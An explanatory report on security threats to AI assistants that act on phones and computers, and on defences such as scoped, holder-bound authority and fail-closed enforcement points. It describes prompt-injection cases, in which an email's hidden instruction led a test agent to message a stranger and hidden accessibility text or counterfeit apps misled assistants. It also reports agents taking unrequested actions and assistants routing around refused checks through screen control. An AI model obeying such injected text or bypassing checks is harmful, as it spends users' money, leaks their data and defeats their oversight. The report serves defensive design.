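# Security threats to AI assistants that act on a user's device, and the defences against them

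## How an assistant gets to act on a device, and five ways this goes wrong

A device-side assistant is an AI system that takes actions on a user's phone or computer, such as sending a message, moving a file or making a payment. Its model may run on the device or in a company's data centre. Examples include Google's Gemini on Android phones and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines. The assistant acts through the user's own access to their money, email and files, and the security problem is to ensure that it uses this access only in ways the user allowed.

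Authority, in this field, means the power to make an action take effect, as distinct from the ability to propose one. A language model can write a payment order to anyone for any sum, but no money moves until a component with access to the account carries it out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, makes this distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and the effects its user has authorised. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft prompted by a dispute over European access rules for outside assistants, bases its entire design on the same distinction.

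Scoped authority covers only a stated action, object, destination and time. Much of the authority on current devices is far broader. Das points out that a phone permission to send messages covers the hundredth message as well as the first.

### Three routes to an effect

Some apps publish a list of functions that an assistant can call. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* describes how this works on Android. A developer marks functions such as creating a note or sending a message, and a software library turns them into a machine-readable list for the operating system to index. The assistant searches the index, picks a function that fits the user's request, fills in the parameters and runs it. The function runs inside the app, on the device, and uses the app's existing state. Apple's *App Intents* describes a similar framework, in which developers declare an app's actions and data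 so that Siri and other system features can find and use them.

When an assistant calls an app's functions, its authority comes from both the operating system and the app. The operating system controls who may call. On Android, an app can always call its own functions, but calling another app's functions requires a privileged permission that only authorised system assistants receive. The app supplies the rest of the authority. If the user is logged in to a banking app, for example, a permitted call can use the app's open session with the bank. The system permission doesn't cover which payments to accept, so the app has to check them itself.

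In the many apps that publish no functions, the assistant can work the screen much as a person would, reading what is displayed and injecting taps and text. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced such a framework for Android in February 2026. It began as a preview on Galaxy S26 phones and some Pixel 10 models, with some food-delivery, grocery and ride apps in the United States and Korea. Users can watch a task and take over by hand, and Google designed Gemini to alert them before a purchase. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini può ordinare la cena al posto nostro su Android*, the automation runs in a virtual window that can reach only selected apps, and it could not access bank accounts at launch. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* quotes warnings in a test version of the Google app that users should supervise Gemini closely and avoid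 screen automation for tasks involving sensitive information.

To control the screen, an assistant needs the operating system's permission to read the display and inject input. It can then normally do whatever the open app lets its user do, because the app treats an injected tap as the user's own. This makes screen control the widest of the three routes. It is also the hardest to check, because a tap at some point on the screen doesn't specify an amount or a payee, so a checking component has to work out from the app's display what the tap will do. Das notes that malware has repeatedly exploited accessibility services, the system features that let assistive software read and operate the screen.

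Connected online accounts let an assistant act without using the apps on the device. The user links a mail, calendar or bank account, and the assistant sends its orders straight to that service's server, often from its own cloud. This usually relies on OAuth, a family of internet standards for delegated access. As Jones and Hardt (2012) summarise in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the assistant's software asks the account's owner for authorisation and receives a grant. It exchanges the grant at an authorisation server for an access token, a string that represents what the grant covers and for how long. The service's server validates this token with each request, so the assistant doesn't need to hold the user's password.

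Real assistants mix these routes. Android Developers expects agents to consider functions on the phone and tools on remote servers together when handling a request. The mix is broader on computers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar assistants, which run commands and work across local files, email, calendars and web services. To do this, a single program needs access to account credentials, keys for paid model services and the user's files.

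### Bearer tokens and holder-bound tokens

Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as a token which any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving that they have a cryptographic key. The example token in their document lasts for an hour, and a stolen copy would work as well as the original during that time.

A holder-bound token works only if the sender proves that it holds the rightful user's key, so someone who copies only the token cannot use it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) standardised one form in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The client software generates a public and a private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With each later request, the client sends a new proof, signed with the private key, that contains the request's type and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the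 token. The receiving server refuses the request if the signature is invalid, the address does not match or the token is tied to another key.

This protection has two gaps that matter for payments. First, the signature covers the type and address of a request but not its body, where a payment order would usually carry the amount and payee. The standard relies on the encrypted connection to protect the message's integrity. Second, an attacker whose code runs inside the client can use the key without extracting it. Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defence against this at this layer, other than keeping the hostile code out, and they place the case out of scope. A holder-bound token gives good evidence of which software sent an order, but no evidence that the user approved it.

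### A 40-euro payment in five steps

Suppose a user asks a phone assistant to pay a named plumber's 40-euro invoice through a banking app. The invoice is in the user's email.

First, the assistant finds the invoice, reads the amount and the account number, and proposes transferring 40 euros from the user's current account to that number. This request has not yet been authorised, and its most sensitive detail, the account number, comes from a document that the user did not write.

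Next, the phone displays the payment, and the user approves it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a code. Zhou and Zhang distinguish an approval, which is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation, from a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions. In a working system, the grant is a stored record that a user or system has allowed something, and it may be based on a confirmation given seconds ago or a permission given last year. Approval of each purchase already exists in consumer products. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Face ID Approval for Agent Purchases*, reports that OpenAI's wallet combines it with tokenised cards, which replace the real card number with a stand-in.

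To make a confirmation precise, the system uses an action record, a machine-readable statement of exactly what the user approved: the action, its arguments, object, destination and expiry. For the payment to the plumber, it would hold a transfer, 40 euros, the invoice number, the plumber's account number and a time limit of perhaps five minutes. The system then computes the record's digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes when any part of the record changes. If someone changes the amount from 40 to 400 euros, the digest no longer matches. A component with a trustworthy copy of the digest can therefore check an order that arrives through untrusted software.

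In the third step, a component outside the assistant, such as the operating system or the bank's server, issues authority. Ideally this authority is scoped to this one transfer and marked with two further values, a nonce and an epoch. A nonce is a value that the bank accepts only once, so a second order with the same nonce fails. (In the DPoP standard, the unique identifier in each proof can do this job. The standard uses "nonce" for a value chosen by the server, which stops an attacker from preparing proofs in advance.) An epoch is a counter that makes old authority invalid in bulk. If the current epoch is 7, the new authority carries a 7. When the user disconnects the assistant, the bank advances the counter to 8, and everything issued under 7 stops working, including forgotten tokens.

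Card payments offer a commercial parallel. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes card credentials that Visa binds to a specific agent, with spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions that the user sets. These limits considerably reduce the possible loss, but they don't by themselves restrict the agent to one specific purchase. Under a 50-euro cap, the agent can still spend 40 euros at the wrong merchant if that merchant is on the permitted list.

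The fourth step is execution. The order reaches the enforcement point, which is the last component an action must pass before it takes effect and must be able to stop it. For a bank transfer this is most naturally the bank's server, and for deleting a local file it is the operating system. The user may have changed their mind since approving the action. Engineers call the time between checking a state and acting on it the check-to-use gap, and the state can change during it. A careful design therefore checks once before it issues authority and again at the enforcement point. The enforcement point should also fail closed, meaning it refuses the action whenever a required check fails or cannot be completed, for instance because the phone has lost its connection.

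In the last step, the bank confirms the transfer and the assistant reports the result to the user. If the confirmation gets lost, the assistant cannot tell whether the plumber has the money, and the obvious remedy is to try again. Zhou and Zhang list this among the hard cases for agents, since a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

The five steps happen in this order only on a well-built route. Under screen control, one tap on the banking app's confirm button can both approve and execute the action. If the assistant can inject that tap, the only separate approval is whatever alert the platform adds. With a connected account, the bank may have issued a broad token months before the request, so approval restrains the assistant only if something checks for it before the assistant uses the token.

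### Five threats

The threats to the plumber's payment differ in where they strike, and so in which check can catch them.

A compromised application can misuse the assistant's power. The attacker may control an app's code or an add-on that the assistant has installed. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills, which are packages that extend OpenClaw-type assistants. They also count over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw itself since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. That count partly reflects how many people were looking, but it is too high to treat compromise as a remote possibility.

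An attacker can also use the assistant's power without taking over any software. *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's classic account of this problem, describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it using its own permission, which the user lacked. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and had no way to keep them apart when it opened a file. When someone who lacks a power gets a program to use its own legitimate power for them, the program is a confused deputy.

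An assistant that reads other people's text may follow instructions contained in it. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested, trusted instructions and untrusted data entered the same model context. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the risk on an Android emulator. The researchers had their agent register for an app and fetch a verification code from email. The email containing the code also included an instruction to send private messages to a stranger, and the agent, which had general permission to read and send mail, sent them. When a prototype limited the agent's permissions to those the task required, the agent could still read the code but could not send anything. This single staged test on the researchers' own agent shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against commercial assistants.

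Substitution changes what is done. For example, the user approves a payment of 40 euros, and the bank receives an order for 400 or for a different invoice. If the change happens before approval, the user confirms a false proposal. If it happens afterwards, the user confirms a true proposal but a different order is sent. Only the later change produces a mismatch with the digest. An assistant can cause much the same result without an attacker. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that the company's agent took actions they had not requested. The bank and the customer may later find it hard to establish whether an attack or the assistant's own error was the cause. Fortune (2026) lists overspending, wrong items and customers who deny having authorised a purchase among the worries about agent payments. An exact record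 of what the user approved would help to prevent and settle such disputes.

Redirection changes where the action goes. The sum remains 40 euros, but the account number belongs to someone other than the plumber, or a file goes to the wrong recipient. This could be called substitution of a single field, but it deserves separate treatment because finding a destination often takes several lookups, such as from a name to a contact and from the contact to an account number. Each lookup can go wrong while the text on the screen remains correct. In the OAuth literature, Jones and Hardt use "token redirect" more narrowly to mean presenting a token made for one server to another server that wrongly accepts it.

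In a replay, a correct and approved action happens again. The plumber receives 40 euros twice, or an attacker who has copied the authority presents it a second time. Every field of the repeated order matches what the user approved, so checking it against the action record does not reveal the replay. The enforcement point therefore has to keep track of what it has already accepted. A legitimate retry after a lost confirmation looks the same to the bank, which has to handle it without paying twice.

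Stale or revoked authority lets an action happen after permission should have ended. For example, the user may have cancelled a payment while it was waiting in a queue, or a task may have finished while its permission remained active. Zhou and Zhang describe a queued message that should be stopped because a contact has changed or approval has been withdrawn. They also describe helper agents that continue after the main agent has changed its plan. Cai and colleagues argue that phone permissions make the problem worse because they belong to the app and persist regardless of what the user currently wants done. A defence against replay will not catch a stale action that has never happened before.

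### What each attacker can reach

How feasible each threat is depends on the attacker's position. The table assumes that the operating system is uncompromised and isolates apps as usual, that the assistant has broad permissions and uses bearer tokens, and that nothing checks the final order against an action record.

| Attacker's position | Misuse of the assistant's power | Substitution | Redirection | Replay | Stale or revoked authority |
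|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web or email content | Yes, by steering the assistant | Yes, through false details or instructions | Yes, through a false destination | Only by prompting the assistant to repeat an action | Only if the assistant still holds old authority |
| Ordinary app on the same device | If the assistant reads its content or accepts its calls | Yes, through data it supplies | Yes, through data it supplies | If it can repeat an accepted call or obtain a token | If old permissions or tokens remain within its reach |
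| Process under the user's account | Yes, through files and credentials it can read | Yes, by altering stored tasks or data | Yes, by altering stored contacts or data | Yes, with copied tokens | Yes, with old tokens that still work |
| The assistant itself | Yes, directly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with tokens it keeps | Yes, until the service refuses them |
| The assistant's cloud service | Yes, through instructions to the device and tokens it stores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, even after the user removes the app |

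Web and email content deserves the most attention in practice, because an attacker can send the user a message without having any access to the device. A process under the user's account is mainly a danger on computers, where a program that the user starts can usually read most of that user's files, whereas phones separate apps more strictly. The last two rows need different remedies, although they look alike. Das treats them as separate threats because software on the device that has not been tampered with can still receive malicious instructions from a compromised backend.

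A system may be secure against an attacker in one of these positions but vulnerable to an attacker in another. Android's privileged permission stops an ordinary app from calling the banking app's functions directly, but it does not protect against a false account number in an invoice that the permitted assistant reads. Holder-bound tokens stop a thief who has only copied a token, but do little against hostile code inside the assistant. The prototype by Cai and colleagues blocked an instruction in an email, under the stated assumptions that the agent was trustworthy, the operating system was uncompromised and the attacker had no privileges on the device. Their test therefore applies to the top row of the table but not to the bottom three.

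Assumptions of this kind define a system's trusted base, the components whose compromise would defeat the protection. A trusted base is easier to defend when it is small and separate from the software that reads strangers' text. But in all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the message-processing code therefore faces no further privilege boundary before reaching the file controls.

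## Checking one action from request to effect, and refusing when a check fails

The fullest published design for giving a phone assistant authority over one action at a time comes from Sangam Das, an independent inventor. Das sets it out in a series of Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. The interoperability draft applies the design to phones. A companion draft, *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), covers AI agents in general and states the rules more briefly and strictly.

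The IETF has not endorsed these drafts. They are individual submissions that lapse after six months and, under a standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. They are useful as a design argument that readers can check step by step, but they are not a standard that a product could meet. The phone draft has also changed quickly. Its first version, *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026), appeared on 19 August 2026 with 130 pages, and the fourth and latest followed on 5 September with 143. Das has patent applications pending on parts of the design, and the companion draft sets no licence terms.

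### One payment, two checks

In the design Das calls execution finality, a request has no effect by itself. When the assistant asks to pay the plumber 40 euros, the phone turns the request into an action record and holds it. In the drafts, this record is called a Candidate Act in a Non-Effective State. Software can store, queue or inspect it, but nothing will carry it out, so a hacked assistant could produce thousands of these records without transferring any money.

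An isolated component, the issuer (Das calls it the Protected Execution Domain), then examines the record. On a phone, it could run in the secure processor that already handles face scans and payment keys. The issuer checks which assistant is asking, whether anyone has tampered with its code, what action it is requesting and who would receive the money. It also checks that the user's permission still stands and that the nonce is new. For a payment, it needs evidence that the user confirmed that specific transfer, such as a face scan given in response to a protected screen showing the amount and payee. Having unlocked the phone that morning is not enough.

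If all these checks succeed, the issuer signs a receipt of what it checked (a Ledger-Anchored Validation Receipt) and releases authority for this one transfer. The issuer must create the receipt before the authority or at the same time, so that no authority circulates without evidence of the check. The authority is holder-bound and covers one action, one destination and one enforcement point. In Das's example, it lasts 30 seconds. The companion draft doesn't allow the issuer to answer with a simple yes, because software between the issuer and the bank could attach that yes to a different order.

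The order and its authority now go to the enforcement point, called the Finality Sink in the drafts, for a final check immediately before the plumber is paid. The enforcement point verifies that the authority is genuine, current, unused and meant for this enforcement point, and that the order matches the one the issuer approved. If so, it marks the authority as used and makes the payment, ideally in one indivisible operation.

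Dropping the final check to reduce overhead would leave every step after the issuer unguarded. *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) gives the example of a secure processor that approves a message to Alice and passes the approval to the operating system, which changes the recipient. If the component that sends messages doesn't verify anything itself, the message goes to the attacker even though the approval was genuine. According to the paper, most safety layers have this weakness because they approve an action early and don't verify what happens to it afterwards. An early check also can't account for a user who may withdraw permission before the action is carried out.

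The issuer is needed even though the enforcement point makes the final decision, because the bank's server receives only an order. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) argues that a signed bank message, an access token or a completed card verification can each be valid when the payment itself is wrong, because a signature authenticates the channel and not the payment. Only the phone can establish that its user confirmed 40 euros to this account, and a part of the phone that the assistant cannot influence has to attest to that confirmation. The enforcement point is still needed as well, because only the bank knows what it is about to pay.

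The final check adds protection only if the enforcement point examines the real order rather than a description of it. Das points out that if a compromised operating system reports that the money is going to the plumber, passing that report to secure hardware does not make it true.

Both checks only compare the order with what the user confirmed, so a criminal's account number passes once the user has accepted it. Das accepts that cryptography can establish which account will receive the money but not whether it belongs to the person the user meant to pay. Das still counts malicious instructions hidden in a web page among the attacks the draft stops, on the grounds that the user never approved the attacker's address. That is right if the attack bypasses the user, but not if the user sees a false detail and accepts it.

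Das has published test code for the phone design, but it covers only message sending and has nine test cases. Separate code for the companion draft has 58 tests and uses a 50-dollar refund as its standard action. The tests include changing the destination or arguments after the issuer has released authority, presenting the authority at the wrong enforcement point, and using a copy of it without the holder's key. The program refused in all these cases and passed every test. But the issuer, the key holder and the enforcement point are all objects in one ordinary Python program, so an attacker inside it could alter any of them. The tests are fair evidence that the rules fit together, but they do not show that a real phone could keep the three parts separate. The evidence on performance is weaker still. The phone draft's figures are estimates, and the companion's median of 0.39 milliseconds comes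 from the same Python program, without secure hardware or a network.

### Why every route must pass the enforcement point

Suppose the bank's app publishes a payment function that applies both checks, and the assistant also has permission to control the screen. If the function refuses an order because the user has not confirmed it, the assistant, or whoever is controlling it, can still fill in the app's ordinary payment form. The app accepts the injected taps and the bank pays, even though both checks on the published function worked correctly.

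This can happen without an attacker. An assistant trying to finish a task may go to the screen simply because the function returned an error. Das mentions a case in which a more capable model attempted a change to a live system that its predecessor, with the same tools, permissions and prompts, had not. The draft gives no source for the case, so it is weak evidence, but it is reasonable to worry that a new model may take an unguarded route that its predecessor ignored.

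Das states the rule as "Govern consequences, not APIs," where an API is a set of functions that one program offers to others. A payment needs the same final check whether the order comes through an API, a browser, a plug-in or a tap on the screen.

A check placed where the operating system injects taps can cover screen control. Das proposes this for agents that operate a computer, and would require separate authority for each step that can change something outside the agent. But a tap does not include the amount or payee of a payment. A cruder remedy is to keep the assistant out of banking apps, as Google did when it launched screen automation. This works as long as the assistant cannot reach the same account another way, such as through the bank's website.

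For payments, the best remedy is usually to put the check where all routes meet, at the bank's server. If the server requires specific authority for every transfer, the check applies whether the order began as a function call or a tap. The user's own payments then need authority too, and the bank must ask for a confirmation that injected taps cannot supply, such as a face scan on a protected screen. Das relies on the same kind of confirmation against malware that simulates a user's gestures.

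For routes that nobody has analysed yet, Das also proposes a general rule, which is to put the enforcement point at the last place where the system can still identify exactly what is about to happen and withhold all of it. If the check comes earlier, software downstream can alter the order after it has been checked, and if it comes later, part of the effect may already have happened. For a payment, that place is where a wallet or payment processor finalises the transaction, after the amount and payee are fixed.

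A strict version of this policy could hurt people who rely on assistive software, since screen readers and switch controls use the same system features as many assistants. Das would check only actions with outside consequences, such as payments and messages, and leave reading, magnification, narration and navigation unchecked. Trusted assistive software could receive limited authority in advance and use a simpler form of confirmation. This division seems right, although people who cannot easily use a face scan or a small confirmation screen would still find it harder than other users to confirm actions.

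It is hard to prove that the list of routes is complete. Das therefore wants the enforcement point to control something the effect requires, such as the key that signs payment orders or decrypts a file. The bank would then reject a payment order sent through a forgotten route. For each kind of effect, the draft also calls for a complete set of guarded exits (a Governed Egress Set) and a signed inventory of them (a Finality Boundary Manifest). Changing the firmware or hardware would invalidate the inventory until someone retested the device.

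Nobody could prove complete coverage on a current phone. Modems and wireless chips run closed firmware, some components can read memory without going through the main processor, and manufacturers do not disclose enough for outsiders to rule out every path. Das concedes this and claims only practical protection against ordinary apps and compromised system software. This gap can matter less for payments than for data. Hostile modem firmware might leak a file, because no other party has to approve the leak. It could not redirect the plumber's 40 euros if the bank requires a signature made with a key that the modem cannot reach.

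*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly from the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes an operating system that removes routes instead of guarding them. An agent declares what its task requires before it starts, and the system creates only the matching functions. An agent that declares no network use has no network functions to call. Everything else that leaves the agent's environment passes through a single gateway, which also keeps the passwords and keys. If the gateway refuses a request, the agent has no screen control or direct connection to fall back on. This is cleaner than guarding dozens of exits, but it suits agents built for such a system, and much of a phone assistant's value lies in operating apps that nobody designed for it.

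### Refusing when a check cannot finish

Both checks depend on components that sometimes fail. Under the companion draft's rule, a timeout, a network failure or a missing record must never count as permission. Applying this rule to the plumber's payment is harder than it seems.

How the assistant should handle a timeout depends on whether the order has gone to the bank. If the issuer doesn't answer, Das suggests giving up after perhaps five seconds and refusing. No authority exists yet, so no money can have moved and the user can safely try again. After the order has gone to the bank, it is too late to refuse, and a timeout may mean only that the confirmation was lost. The assistant should then tell the user that the outcome is unknown, rather than that the payment failed, and ask the bank about this particular payment. Any retry should carry the same transaction identifier so that the bank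 can recognise it.

If the enforcement point cannot find out whether the user has disconnected the assistant, the fail-closed rule requires it to refuse the action. Das's phone draft contradicts itself on this point. It requires a current revocation check at the moment of effect and warns that the design fails if the status is stale. Yet it also allows phones to store revocation status for hours or days to save battery power, and it advises moving the online check to after the effect, for audit purposes only, to avoid delays. An assistant disconnected at noon could then still make a payment at three. The companion draft is stricter and requires either refusal or a more thorough check whenever revocation is uncertain. Payments should follow the stricter rule, which need not add much overhead if the bank keeps the revocation record on the same system that executes transfers.

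A lost database is more dangerous because it may not look like a failure. The enforcement point keeps a record of the authority it has already accepted. If an empty record replaces it, every old authority appears unused, and a check finishes normally but gives the wrong answer. Restoring an old backup causes the same problem for everything accepted since the backup. The system therefore has to detect when its record has reverted to an earlier state, for example by comparing it with a hardware counter that can only increase. Once it detects a loss, the safe course is to advance the epoch, refuse everything issued earlier and ask users to approve pending payments again. The bank's ledger can show whether the plumber has already received the money.

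Routinely deleting old records can have a similar effect. Das suggests that a phone running short of memory should immediately delete old entries from its record of used authority. This is safe only for entries whose authority has already expired. A phone can easily meet this condition when authority lasts between 30 seconds and five minutes, as in the draft's estimates, but if a permission lasts a month, the phone would have to keep the entry for the whole month.

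An offline phone cannot complete a bank transfer, so the order has to wait. If the phone reconnects after the authority has expired, the bank should refuse the order and the user should have to confirm it again, however inconvenient that is. Sending it automatically with fresh authority would assume that the user still wants to pay. But a lost connection is no reason to refuse an action that takes effect on the phone itself, such as deleting a local file, if the phone holds everything required for the check.

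A refusal can also leave a task half finished. If the assistant marks the invoice as paid, tells the plumber to expect the money and then fails to get the payment authorised, no money is sent, but the message cannot be unsent. Das recommends preparing the steps first and performing the least reversible ones last. For this task, the payment should also come before any step that reports it as done.

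### What refusal costs

A system built to refuse will sometimes refuse legitimate requests, and attackers can make it do so, as Das acknowledges. A hostile app could flood the issuer with requests, use up its storage or interfere with the service that reports revocations. This could keep the plumber from getting the 40 euros, even though the app would not gain the money. The draft's countermeasures are mostly familiar: a quota for each app, limited queues, capacity reserved for critical actions, and filtering before requests reach the secure processor. They reduce the problem but don't remove it. Neither of the two main drafts measures how often legitimate actions would fail, which is a serious omission for anyone deciding whether ordinary users would accept the design.

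Refusals can leak information too. A hostile app can learn something about the user from an error message stating that a payee is blocked or that a certain file needs special permission. Das would give the requesting app a plain refusal and keep the detailed reason in a protected log. The user can read that log, and the phone should probably also show the reason on its own screen, because people who cannot see why their payments fail will be tempted to switch the protection off.

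For a payment like the plumber's, refusal is still the better default. A late payment is a nuisance, whereas the user may never recover money sent to a criminal. The user can also pay by hand in the banking app, provided that this doesn't depend on the component that failed and that the assistant can't use the same path. A call to the emergency services is different, because delay may be the greater harm. Actions that reduce the assistant's power are also different. A user should be able to disconnect the assistant or freeze a card even when the issuer is down, because refusing would preserve the authority that the user wants to end.

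Some systems need a degraded mode, in which they keep working with less evidence than usual. The phone draft is also inconsistent about this. One passage allows no degraded modes, while another allows a shorter path to approval when a service fails or the phone is offline. The two passages are compatible only if the final check always takes place, which Das requires. In degraded mode, that check may rely on facts the issuer confirmed less recently. Before the failure, the issuer can grant a limited allowance with an expiry time, a maximum number or value of actions, and a restricted set of destinations. The enforcement point then counts down the allowance locally and refuses further actions when it runs out.

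A degraded mode is defensible when the user or the bank has set such limits in advance, the enforcement point is working, and everyone can tolerate losing the full allowance. Small bus fares up to a weekly total might qualify. The plumber's payment would not, because the payee is new and nobody granted an allowance before the failure. Das similarly requires a more thorough check for high-value payments and changed destinations. If a system skips the final check when it is overloaded, an attacker can cause the overload to get actions through unchecked, so this does not count as a degraded mode in this sense.

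### What the design has to trust

If the design works as intended, the two checks hold even when the assistant, its cloud service and ordinary apps are all hostile. But Das does not claim the system is secure if an attacker controls the trusted hardware, the issuer or the cryptographic keys it relies on. The table lists other components whose failure would compromise the plumber's payment or a similar action.

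| Component | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|
| Issuer and its signing key | Valid authority for any action, which the final check will accept |
| Enforcement point | Actions without authority, whatever the issuer decided |
| Confirmation screen and sensors | The user sees one payment and confirms another, and both checks pass |
| Record of used and revoked authority | Old approvals work again |
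| Clock | Expired authority still passes |
| Policy and the power to change it | The checks run correctly but allow the wrong actions |
| Firmware and hardware on other routes | Leaks and other effects that need no protected key |

How much the scheme relies on the operating system depends on how much of the design a manufacturer puts into separate hardware. Das wants the issuer and the final check to withstand a compromised operating system. Existing phones could adopt the scheme through software updates, but some enforcement points would then be part of the operating system, and an attacker who took it over would control them. In the draft, Das accepts that a software-only version gives weaker protection and objects to selling it as equivalent. A buyer should therefore ask which components run outside the operating system, and whether the confirmation screen is one of them.

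Das would keep the issuer small by limiting it to keys, counters and short digests, and excluding language models, browsers and complex policy engines. Zhao and colleagues also want a minimal trusted core, but they assume that policies and human approvals come from a trusted source. This leaves open how to protect an approval screen from the software around it.

Policy is the least technical entry in the table and may be the hardest to secure. If the phone's manufacturer writes the rules, signs them and can change them at will, secure hardware will enforce an unfair or careless rule as strictly as a good one. Das suggests that an independent body co-sign the policy, or that the manufacturer publish a digest of each version so that outsiders can see when it changes. Neither measure would limit the damage from a stolen issuer key, because the thief could sign payments even under a good policy.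 To limit that damage, the bank needs its own restrictions, such as a daily maximum or a delay before the first payment to a new account, which it applies even when the authority looks valid.

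## Limiting what a compromised app or assistant can do

A bank's daily limit reduces the possible loss once an attacker has valid authority. Boundaries inside the phone and the assistant's cloud service work earlier, by limiting how much authority an attacker gains from taking over one component. Which boundary matters depends on whether the attacker controls another app, the assistant or its cloud service.

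### Which component the attacker controls

Suppose a user installs a game written by a criminal, while the assistant works as designed. The phone's operating system gives the game its own process and storage, so the game cannot read the banking app's session or call its payment function. To get further, the attacker has to use the assistant's wider access, either by feeding it false content or by stealing its credentials. The operating system's separation between apps should prevent the theft of credentials, and the assistant should verify which program is calling it. Muse, the assistant that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, has had flaws of this kind on phones and computers. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes one that could have let a malicious Android app obtain credentials from a privileged part of the Muse app. Infobae's *Investigadores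 hallaron más de 6.800 chats privados de la IA Muse* (2026) mentions another that let any app on a computer take over the user's Muse account, which Meta fixed within hours of the news.

The operating system's separation between apps no longer helps much if an attacker controls the assistant's own code, or a component such as an add-on or the program that opens documents. The attacker can use everything that component can reach, which may include the user's banking session. Only a boundary outside the compromised component can contain the attack, and many assistants have few internal boundaries. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that five widely used agents are in effect operating systems, since they manage files, processes and network connections, but have almost none of the protections that operating systems have developed over five decades.

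Written instructions to the model cannot replace those protections. A classic standard requires a component that controls access to be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering and open to verification. *Ring-0 by Default* concludes that rules in a prompt meet none of these criteria. Pirch and colleagues similarly point out that the security guidance OpenClaw-type assistants store in text files takes effect only through the model, so text that the model reads later can override it.

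A compromised cloud service is harder to detect from the phone, because the code on the phone is genuine and the attacker's instructions come from the usual server over the usual encrypted connection. The attacker can trigger any action that the phone performs on the server's instruction alone, possibly for many customers at once, and can use any tokens stored in the cloud. The phone or the bank should therefore treat the server's instructions as proposals and require the user to confirm them in a way that the server cannot fake.

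Ordinary engineering mistakes can open a cloud service to attack. Meta paid a researcher $300,000 for finding one about four months before Muse's launch. According to eWEEK, after a system migration, outside requests could carry a mark that an authentication check accepted as a sign of internal origin. The researcher reached conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta's staff used for testing. Meta shut down the service and fixed the flaw, but it has not disclosed what the tokens permitted, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm an attacker could have done.

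Muse runs in Meta's cloud, which also holds the credentials for the user's connected accounts. Users therefore have to rely mainly on Meta's internal boundaries and on whatever checks the bank makes. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises a version later in the year that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta cannot access it. This implies that Meta can access the current version.

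### How screen control weakens the app sandbox

Phones limit the damage from a bad app by running each app in a sandbox, a restricted environment with its own storage and permissions. Sandboxes work well as long as apps don't need to see or operate one another. An assistant that operates the screen needs to do both, and on Android it can get this power through an accessibility service or system-level input injection.

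Any developer can offer an accessibility service, and the user decides whether to switch it on. The service receives a structured description of the screen, called the accessibility tree, which lists elements such as buttons and text fields, and it can operate those elements. Screen readers need this access to be useful to blind people. But *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), which analyses third-party Android agents, points out that accessibility services observe every app, so switching one on gives a single program a view across all the sandboxes. Some agent frameworks instead control the phone through a debugging interface meant for developers. The paper faults the frameworks rather than the interface, because they use a testing tool in everyday operation and remove protections intended for ordinary users.

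System-level input injection requires a permission that the phone's manufacturer controls. ByteDance's Doubao assistant has this permission on the Nubia M153. According to *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), it reads the phone's screen with a vision model and simulates taps across apps. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined Doubao's permissions and tested its behaviour from the outside. One component could read the screen's contents, inject any input and run other apps on a virtual display. They call this combination "God Mode" and argue that an attacker who compromised the agent would in effect control the whole device.

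Either mechanism leaves the sandboxes in place, so the criminal's game still cannot open the bank's files. But the assistant can now read from one app and type into another, and the operating system permits each step. In one test, Zou and colleagues asked Doubao to forward a recently received message that contained sensitive content such as a verification code. Doubao sent it to another contact without filtering it.

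An app can also feed hostile content to an uncompromised assistant. *Not an A11y* (2026) includes an attack that hides text in accessibility data, where the assistant reads it but the user cannot see it. Apps can also draw over one another, which lets an attacker swap a screen while the assistant is working. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* notes that Android gives third-party agents no trusted sign that a system dialog is genuine. Doubao also could not reliably recognise apps. When Zou and colleagues installed counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail, it opened them as if they were real.

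Existing restrictions mostly block the assistant from actions that could do harm. In the tests, Doubao could not take screenshots of pages that an app had marked as protected. Doubao also refused to transfer money or delete email. These measures would keep the plumber's 40 euros safe, but the user would have to make the payment by hand. However, Zou and colleagues list a permission to capture protected video among those that Doubao holds. If that permission works as its name suggests, the screenshot block depends partly on how ByteDance chooses to use it.

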